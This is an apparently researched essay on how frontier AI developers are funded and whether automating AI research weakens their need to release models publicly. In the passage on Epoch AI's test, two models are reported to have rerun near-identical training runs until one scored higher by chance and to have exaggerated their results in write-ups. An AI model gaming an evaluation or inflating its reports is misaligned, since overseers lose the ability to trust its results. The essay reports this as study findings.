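SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a much weaker source of funds than Alphabet or Meta. Its AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion and capital spending of $16.4 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The segment that includes Starlink, its satellite internet service, had an operating profit of $2.37 billion, which covers only a seventh of that spending.

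The rest comes partly from investors and lenders. Analysts forecast that SpaceX's debt will rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). SpaceX held $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, according to its quarterly report to the US securities regulator (SpaceX, 2026, *Form 10-Q*). It plans capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). Cash alone would cover about four months at that rate. But SpaceX also has income and other investments, and it can slow construction more easily than Anthropic can cancel most of its contracts.

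xAI's chatbot, Grok, is only one of the AI segment's sources of revenue. SpaceX attributes the segment's growth mainly to new cloud agreements, its purchase of the coding tool Cursor and wider use of Grok. It leases computing power to both Anthropic and Google. If Anthropic paid the full $1.25 billion a month under its first agreement throughout the quarter, it provided half of the segment's revenue.

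These leases lower the cost of delaying a new version of Grok. Suppose the new version would earn $100 million a month on chips that SpaceX could lease to another developer for $80 million. A month's delay would then cost $20 million instead of $100 million. The saving is smaller in practice because few customers want a lease that lasts only a month.

SpaceX therefore seems to be under the most pressure to find customers for its data centers, whether or not they use Grok. It has chosen to rent chips to xAI's rivals and to buy Cursor, a product that already had users. In 2025, before it belonged to SpaceX, xAI launched major versions of Grok at intervals of 142 and 131 days, a slower pace than OpenAI's. The slower pace may reflect how long the models took to develop, so it does not show that xAI held finished models back.

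### DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax

DeepSeek's early money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it had never raised money from outside investors. It first did so in June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion). Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang provided about 20 billion yuan himself. According to a source, Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

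DeepSeek then raised another 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. State investors supplied 27% of the money and technology companies almost 42%. The investors include Tencent, China Mobile and the battery maker CATL, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Some may care as much about access to strong models or China's technological independence as about DeepSeek's sales.

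Together, the two rounds raised around $23 billion, enough for about 23 of the largest training runs of 2025. DeepSeek therefore has little immediate need for revenue. Judging from Liang's stated aims and the decision to give away R1's weights, DeepSeek's strongest motive for releasing models is probably recognition for its research, which helps it recruit.

Zhipu, also called Z.AI, and MiniMax depend much more on the stock market. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong, and both are growing quickly but losing money. Beijing Business Today's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), a comparison of their half-year results, gives these figures:

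| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan (about $141 million) | $117 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.96 billion yuan (about $290 million) | $293 million |
| Change in adjusted loss | 12% larger | 111% larger |

The adjusted figures leave out some accounting charges. With those charges included, both companies' losses shrank, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) and *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026).

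Zhipu and MiniMax each have adjusted losses of just under $50 million a month, but Zhipu can raise money far more cheaply. In June the stock market valued Zhipu at $95 billion and MiniMax at $17.7 billion. Selling new shares worth 1% of each company's value could have covered about 20 months of losses at Zhipu and less than four months at MiniMax.

Investors pay more for Zhipu because they think it has better models, according to Huxiu's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026). Zhipu had only 1.2 times MiniMax's revenue but was worth 4.6 times as much. So the strongest pressure on both companies is probably to support their share prices with visibly better models. On August 31, MiniMax's shares rose 16% amid news of its H3 Max product. Zhipu's rose almost 10% the same day, so part of MiniMax's gain was probably not specific to the company.

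The pressure may build before January 2027, when early shareholders in both companies will be free to sell large holdings. In July, MiniMax's shares fell 18% on the first day that holders of a smaller block were free to sell.

A change in how Zhipu earns money has also made new models more important. In the first half of 2026, 86.5% of its revenue came from customers who paid by usage. A year earlier, 85% had come from installing models on customers' own servers. Wang Chao, the founder of a Chinese think tank, told Beijing Business Today that revenue from usage depends almost entirely on how good the model is. Customers who pay by usage can switch to a better model without replacing one installed on their own servers.

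Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 around August 14, according to related coverage listed by Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026), and published its results 17 days later. The Paper's *港股大模型“双雄”上半年成绩单* (2026) reports that Zhipu's run-rate revenue had reached $1.6 billion by the end of August. That is more than five times its average rate in the first half. Most of the growth may have come before GLM-5.3, and one launch shortly before a results date is weak evidence of deliberate timing.

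### Companies with no main product yet

Safe Superintelligence raised money with nothing on sale, so it had no customers to lose by waiting. Thinking Machines Lab could lose only the customers of its product Tinker. The main pressure on such companies is probably to keep investors and researchers confident until they have something to show. Both companies have lost senior staff to larger rivals.

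A company in this position can delay a release without losing sales, but it has no sales revenue to make its funding last longer. If Safe Superintelligence spent $1 billion a year, the roughly $3 billion it raised would last three years. If it also needed one training run of the largest size each year, the money would last 18 months.

### Whether richer developers release more slowly

A developer with plenty of money would presumably take longer to release a model, because it can afford to wait. This is hard to test directly, since developers rarely disclose how long they hold a finished model before releasing it. The number of launches is a poor substitute because it also depends on how quickly a company develops new models.

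Google is the clearest example of a wealthy company that still felt pressure to release quickly. It had enough money to wait both when it refused to release a chatbot and when it later hurried to launch Bard, but by then ChatGPT threatened its profitable search business. A less wealthy company with no search engine would have had less to lose.

Meta gave Llama away and did not need to sell it, which challenges the claim's main assumption that companies release models to make money from them. Llama's release shows that a company that doesn't need AI revenue can still have reasons to release a model. It does not show that Meta released Llama quickly, because the time between the model's first internal use and its release is unknown.

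DeepSeek's example suggests that a low need for revenue can even encourage a more complete release. Publishing a model's weights lets other companies run it and compete for the same customers. Suppose a developer could earn $100 million from a closed model but only $40 million if it published the weights. A company with a rich backer can give up the $60 million for recognition, while one short of cash might not. But Zhipu needs sales and still publishes weights, because many customers would rather pay Zhipu to run the model than run it themselves.

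OpenAI's history also doesn't fit the claim well. It tested GPT-4 for about six months, but by April 2025 it reportedly gave some testers only days, even though it had just announced a $40 billion funding round. Its spending had also grown, so the extra money didn't necessarily give it more freedom to wait.

Some decisions are consistent with the claim that money lets a developer delay a release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview two months after raising $30 billion, which would have been much harder for a company about to run out of cash. But OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while losing billions of dollars a quarter. Money probably determines how long a developer can wait, while its other businesses and its competitors have more influence on whether it wants to.

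DeepSeek may offer a better test in the next few years, because it had no outside investors until June 2026 and now has many. If outside investment creates urgency, DeepSeek's release lag should shorten. Researchers would need to measure that lag rather than the frequency of launches, because the new money will also pay for chips, which could make launches more frequent without any extra pressure.

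In the table below, the main pressures are inferences from each company's finances and conduct, and the runways are rough estimates.

| Developer | Funding source | Runway | Main pressure | Observed release behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits and new shares | No fixed limit while Alphabet is profitable | Protecting search | Refused to release a chatbot in 2021, then launched Bard within four months of ChatGPT |
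| Meta | Advertising profits | No fixed limit while Meta is profitable | Showing results from AI spending | Gave away Llama's weights; launched its first "frontier model" in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | AI sales and private investors | About two years | Covering its losses | Launched often, sometimes after short tests; cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic | AI sales and shareholders | About three years from late 2027 if revenue stalls | Increasing sales to pay for computing power it has ordered | Launched often; withheld Mythos Preview from the public |
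| xAI | SpaceX's revenue, investors and lenders | Cash for about four months of SpaceX's planned capital spending | Finding customers for data centers | Launched major versions of Grok more than four months apart in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund and founder; outside investors since June 2026 | Enough money for about 23 of the largest training runs of 2025 | Recognition for its research | Published R1's weights before it had outside investors |
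| Zhipu and MiniMax | AI sales and public shareholders | Selling 1% more shares would cover losses for about 20 months (Zhipu) or under four (MiniMax) | Supporting the share price | Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 17 days before its half-year results |
| Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab | Private investors | Three years for Safe Superintelligence if it spends $1 billion a year | Keeping investors and researchers | Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion with no release; Thinking Machines first released a tool for other companies' models |

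## Whether the need for outside revenue weakens as AI automates research

Customers, investors and parent companies all create some urgency in return for their money. Research automation, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, could weaken that urgency. A developer whose newest model greatly speeds up its own research might prefer to keep the model rather than sell it. That would make sense if four things were true:

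1. Using the model internally is worth more than selling it.
2. The developer can pay for computing power without selling its newest model.
3. Investors accept private evidence of progress.
4. Rivals can't use the interval to take its customers.

Even then, the developer might need outside revenue, but it could earn that revenue by selling an older model. Its need to release its newest model could therefore weaken long before its need for revenue does.

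### The smallest share of chips that customers must get

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power, which cost 100 a year in total. Each unit it uses to serve customers earns 4, and the units it uses for research earn nothing directly. Leaving out salaries, the developer can pay its computing bill if

4 × units for customers + investors' money + private income ≥ 100

Private income is what the developer earns by using its own models, for example to trade shares. With no private income or outside money, at least 25% of the chips must serve customers. If investors put in 60 a year, customers have to cover only the other 40, and the minimum falls to 10%.

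Automation makes research more valuable, but it changes this minimum only if it brings in money or cuts costs:

| Change, starting from no outside money | Minimum share for customers |
|---|---|
| Research becomes twice as productive | 25% |
| Private use of models earns 20 a year | 20% |
| The bill for the same chips falls to 80 | 20% |
| Answers need half as much computing power, and prices hold | 12.5% |
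| Answers need half as much computing power, but competition halves prices | 25% |

A developer well above the minimum can still respond to automation by moving chips into research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper on racing, assumes that a lab gives customers 45% of its computing power, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. That lab would earn 180 and could move 20 units of computing power from customers to research before it had trouble paying its costs.

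Anthropic also seems to have earned more from customers than it needed to pay for its computing in the first half of 2026. Kahn estimates that it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, who paid it $16.28 billion, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent. Its whole computing bill was roughly $8.9 billion, so serving customers took about 27% of the bill. At the same rate of return, 15% would have brought in enough to pay the whole bill. The 15% figure is rough because it leaves out salaries and assumes that the least profitable customers paid as much per unit of computing as the average.

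The minimum may rise as Anthropic's compute commitments fall due. The company will have far more chips and may have to lower its prices to find enough customers for them. If each unit in the example earned 2 instead of 4, the minimum would be 50%.

### How much AI already speeds up research

METR estimates that Anthropic is developing models about twice as fast as before, based on 11 weeks of work between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The size of the speed-up is less certain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the evaluators analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times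 when they include other companies' models.

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, according to a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from using more computing power and from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and only the methods have sped up, they must be improving three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, it must have grown ninefold (three squared).

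Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models, compared with the fourfold gain they reported from Mythos Preview. These reports are impressions, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

A tenfold gain in output is also hard to achieve. If AI made half of a researcher's work instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, output would only double. To increase output tenfold, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work.

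#### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

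In its S-1, Anthropic said it might imminently meet this threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so the statement is partly a forecast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

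#### OpenAI's pretraining data

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

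The acceleration fits the idea that AI is speeding up research, but the data do not show the cause. OpenAI may have trained larger models or focused on pretraining again. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), posted on Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI admits that its test data are limited.

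In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He notes that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Broader capability indexes do not show the same sudden change as OpenAI's loss. One possible explanation, which METR researchers offer only as a hypothesis, is that models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article.

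#### A test without human researchers

The main evidence on the other side is a test described in Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It examined whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and neither had seen the researchers' paper.

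Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, still fell short of the human method, even though they had probably learned about it during their own training.

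These results are compatible with METR's, because METR studied people working with AI and Epoch AI studied AI working without them. A model that writes code and runs experiments very quickly could speed up a laboratory even if it rarely has a good idea of its own. But Epoch AI tested only one invention, and the two main models it used were a generation old when it published.

As long as people have to choose the ideas and check the results, a developer that automates research still has to pay researchers. Automation also increases the demand for chips, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. In Cotra's simple model, doubling the computing power for experiments would speed up the discovery of better methods by about 40%, so a developer with plenty of automated labour would still have good reason to buy more chips.

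### Whether private use is worth more than sales

Anthropic has told investors to expect AI research to be automated. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making this automation, which the company calls "closing the loop", the core business plan, and as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. But Anthropic also says in the S-1 that it must expand revenue rapidly to pay for computing power, so the plan to automate research does not replace selling models.

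The best objection to this premise is that a developer can release a model and still use it for its own research, while filters like Fable 5's can limit how rivals use it. Rivals also lack the developer's chips. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely estimates that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as the public can. If so, the developer would keep much of the advantage of internal use after a release.

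Serving customers takes chips away from research, but a few more chips would speed up research relatively little. Gan assumes that quadrupling a lab's research computing only doubles its research pace. For a lab on the 18-month racing path described earlier, Gan calculates that devoting one more percentage point of its computing power to research would save 0.11 months, or about three days.

By the same formula, a lab that moved 15 percentage points of its chips from customers to research would need about 16.6 months instead of 18. But this assumes that its stock of chips keeps doubling every six months despite the lost revenue. If the stock doubled every eight months instead, the lab would need 18.2 months, slightly longer than if it had kept its customers. A modest slowdown in buying chips can therefore cancel the benefit of using more of them for research.

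Sales are most useful to a developer that is trying to grow. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a "flywheel" in which more revenue pays for more computing power. By its calculations, the revenue of the leading developers, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Few investors could have replaced revenue that was growing so quickly.

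Exclusive use of its own models might become much more valuable to a developer later. In Gan's scenario, progress speeds up so much that the lab takes 15 of the 18 months to get halfway and only three to do the rest. By the end, a developer that released its models three months late could have internal models ahead of its public ones by half of the total progress. Near the end of that period, a developer might reasonably give up a lot of revenue to keep its methods and models from rivals.

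Cotra thinks this acceleration could compound very quickly, but Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* If progress stays at about twice its earlier pace, exclusive use will become more valuable, but there will be no final few months in which its value outweighs everything else.

### Paying with older models and private income

A developer can meet the minimum in the example by selling an older model. The next table assumes that the newest model earns 4 per unit of computing power and that the developer gets no outside money. It uses Gan's assumption about how research pace depends on computing power, and leaves out safety research.

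| What the developer sells | Earnings per unit | Minimum share for customers | Research pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its newest model | 4 | 25% | 100% |
| An older model, with nothing better on the market | 3 | 33% | 94% |
| An older model, after a rival launches a better one | 1.5 | 67% | 67% |
| An older model, after prices collapse | 0.8 | Impossible | – |

If no rival has a better model than the one a developer has already released, the developer can withhold its newest model and lose 6% of its research speed, which could be worthwhile. Once a rival overtakes the released model, withholding the newest one slows research by a third, because the developer needs far more chips to earn the same money.

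The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that older models can cover a developer's costs for a while, but the suspension lasted less than three weeks and customers expected the model back.

#### Earning money without customers for the model

Developers could have less need to sell their models if they earned money by using them privately. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a blog essay, predicts that developers will increasingly use their best models to run their own businesses. Its main example is financial trading, in which firms earn about $200 billion a year after trading losses. If a second firm copies a trading method, the two compete for the same bargains, which shrinks the total profit and splits it between them. A developer that sold its model to every trading firm would therefore lose much of the advantage of having it alone.

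Anthropic's payments for computing power will average about $116 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030. To cover them by trading alone, it would need 58% of the trading industry's current income. Even a tenth of that income, which would be a remarkable success, would bring in $20 billion, or 17% of the payments. In the worked example, private income of 17 lowers the minimum share for customers only from 25% to about 21%.

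Medicine is another possibility, and the essay mentions that Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, which could help it discover drugs. New drugs usually take years to test, so they are unlikely to pay for chips due next year. A reader of the essay objected that AI executives lack the skills to run a pharmaceutical company, and expected developers to begin with software businesses instead.

Another reader asked why shopping centres rent out their units instead of running the shops themselves. The usual reason is that shopkeepers know their own trade better. Specialists in most industries may likewise know their trade better than AI developers do, in which case developers would earn more by selling them models than by competing with them. The comparison would weaken if AI could supply the specialist knowledge too.

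#### Selling products instead of models

A developer could also stop renting out its best model to other companies and use it in its own products. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that this may be the best move for a company with a narrow lead, which could then build products that competitors can't match. It argues that a company with a long lead should sell its model at a high price, and that a company level with several others should compete on products.

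This would not necessarily lead developers to release less. If Anthropic put its best model only in Claude Code, other companies could no longer build on it directly, but paying customers would still use it. The model would stay private only if Anthropic used it to design products that ran on a weaker model.

Big Technology acknowledges that such a move would probably destroy revenue from companies that build on the models. Anthropic would have the most to lose, since most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. OpenAI's Sam Altman rejected the idea in an interview, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." He has a commercial reason to reassure customers, so his statement is only modest evidence of what OpenAI would do with a much more valuable model.

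The timing also makes it hard to rely on private income. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for computing power in the 12 months to September 2027. Even on this fast schedule, it has to pay most of that before automated research could create large new businesses.

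### Whether investors would accept private evidence

Investors' money can substitute for sales only if it keeps coming. If investors covered 60% of Anthropic's average payments after September 2027, as they do in the example, the company would have to raise about $70 billion from them every year. That is not much less than the $81.3 billion its record public share sale raised.

The essay on private businesses argues that investors can support unprofitable developers for about one more large funding round. This now looks too pessimistic. At its share price on December 3, Anthropic could raise $70 billion by selling about 3% of the company. Developers with rich parent companies or backers may be able to operate at a loss for even longer. But Anthropic's share price depends on what investors expect it to earn. If the company stopped selling its best models and revenue stalled, it might have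 to sell a much larger stake to raise the same sum.

Developers are finding ways to give investors credible evidence without releasing a model. METR's report on Anthropic covered unreleased models, and an outside evaluator's findings are harder to dismiss than a company's own. OpenAI's loss data include a model that only its staff could use. Pachocki gives safety as the reason for publishing the data, but they also give investors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, as he admits they do for competitors.

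Both kinds of evidence leave out what investors most want to know. A model's low loss does not show that customers will pay for it, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. It is also harder for a company to share private evidence selectively once it has listed its shares.

Anthropic's listing is a weak test of whether investors still care about sales. METR published its assessment two weeks beforehand, so investors could have paid extra for a company whose research was accelerating. They valued it at about 22 times annual revenue, up from 20.5 times in May. The small increase might reflect METR's findings, general demand for AI shares or different ways of calculating revenue. It does not suggest that investors had stopped caring about sales.

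### Whether rivals would take the customers

A company gives up much less by withholding its newest model when its rivals are far behind, but the leading developers are currently close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top place on Epoch AI's capability index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 and was closer to the leaders than Gemini had been since February. A company that kept its next model private would soon have been selling a worse model than its rivals' best.

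Big Technology draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the crowded market. It argues that with perhaps five to seven companies near the front, competition lowers the price of access to models and makes selling them less attractive. Lower prices do weaken the case for sales, but competition also makes secrecy less useful. If three companies have equally good private models, none gains a lead over the others by withholding its own. A developer with a long lead would benefit most from keeping its model private, but it could also charge the most for access.

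All the leading developers might hold back their newest models at once. Each could then keep selling an older model without losing customers to a better one. But any of them could win customers by releasing its newest model, and the temptation to do so would grow as computing bills came due. Open-weight models would also limit how long the developers could wait, since these models are only about four months behind and customers can get them for free.

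Lock-in could keep existing customers for several months, but it doesn't attract new ones, and a company that has ordered several times its current computing power needs many new customers.

### Signs that would separate the two views

One view is that developers will keep their best models for private use. The other is that computing bills and competition will go on forcing them to release. The two lead to different predictions:

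| What to measure | If private use replaces sales | If developers still need to release |
|---|---|---|
| Release lag | Lengthens, most of all for models that are good at AI research | Stays at weeks or a few months |
| Share of computing power that serves customers | Falls towards the minimum | Holds steady or rises as bills come due |
| Gap between the best internal and best public model | Widens with each generation | Widens before a launch and narrows after it |
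| Income from trading, drugs and other private uses | Pays a substantial part of the computing bill | Remains small |
| Response to a rival's better model | The developer keeps its best model private and accepts lost sales | The developer launches soon afterwards |

Outsiders can already follow some of these. As a listed company, Anthropic has to report its revenue and costs every quarter, so outsiders should be able to estimate roughly how much computing power it uses to serve customers. Developers could update their loss curves to show how far internal models have moved ahead, but the curves would miss improvements from post-training. The release lag is the hardest to follow because developers seldom reveal it.

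A longer lag before release would not by itself show that a developer needs outside revenue less, because safety testing, a government review or a shortage of chips could also cause it. A delay for testing should end once the model passes, and one caused by a shortage should end when new data centers open. A fall in the share of chips serving customers is ambiguous too, since more efficient models need fewer chips to serve the same people.

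The clearest sign of a weaker need for outside revenue would be a developer refusing to sell its best model after a rival had overtaken the models it was selling, even though it had finished its tests and had spare chips. Mythos Preview is not such a case, because Anthropic was short of chips at the time and began selling a model of the same class about two months later.
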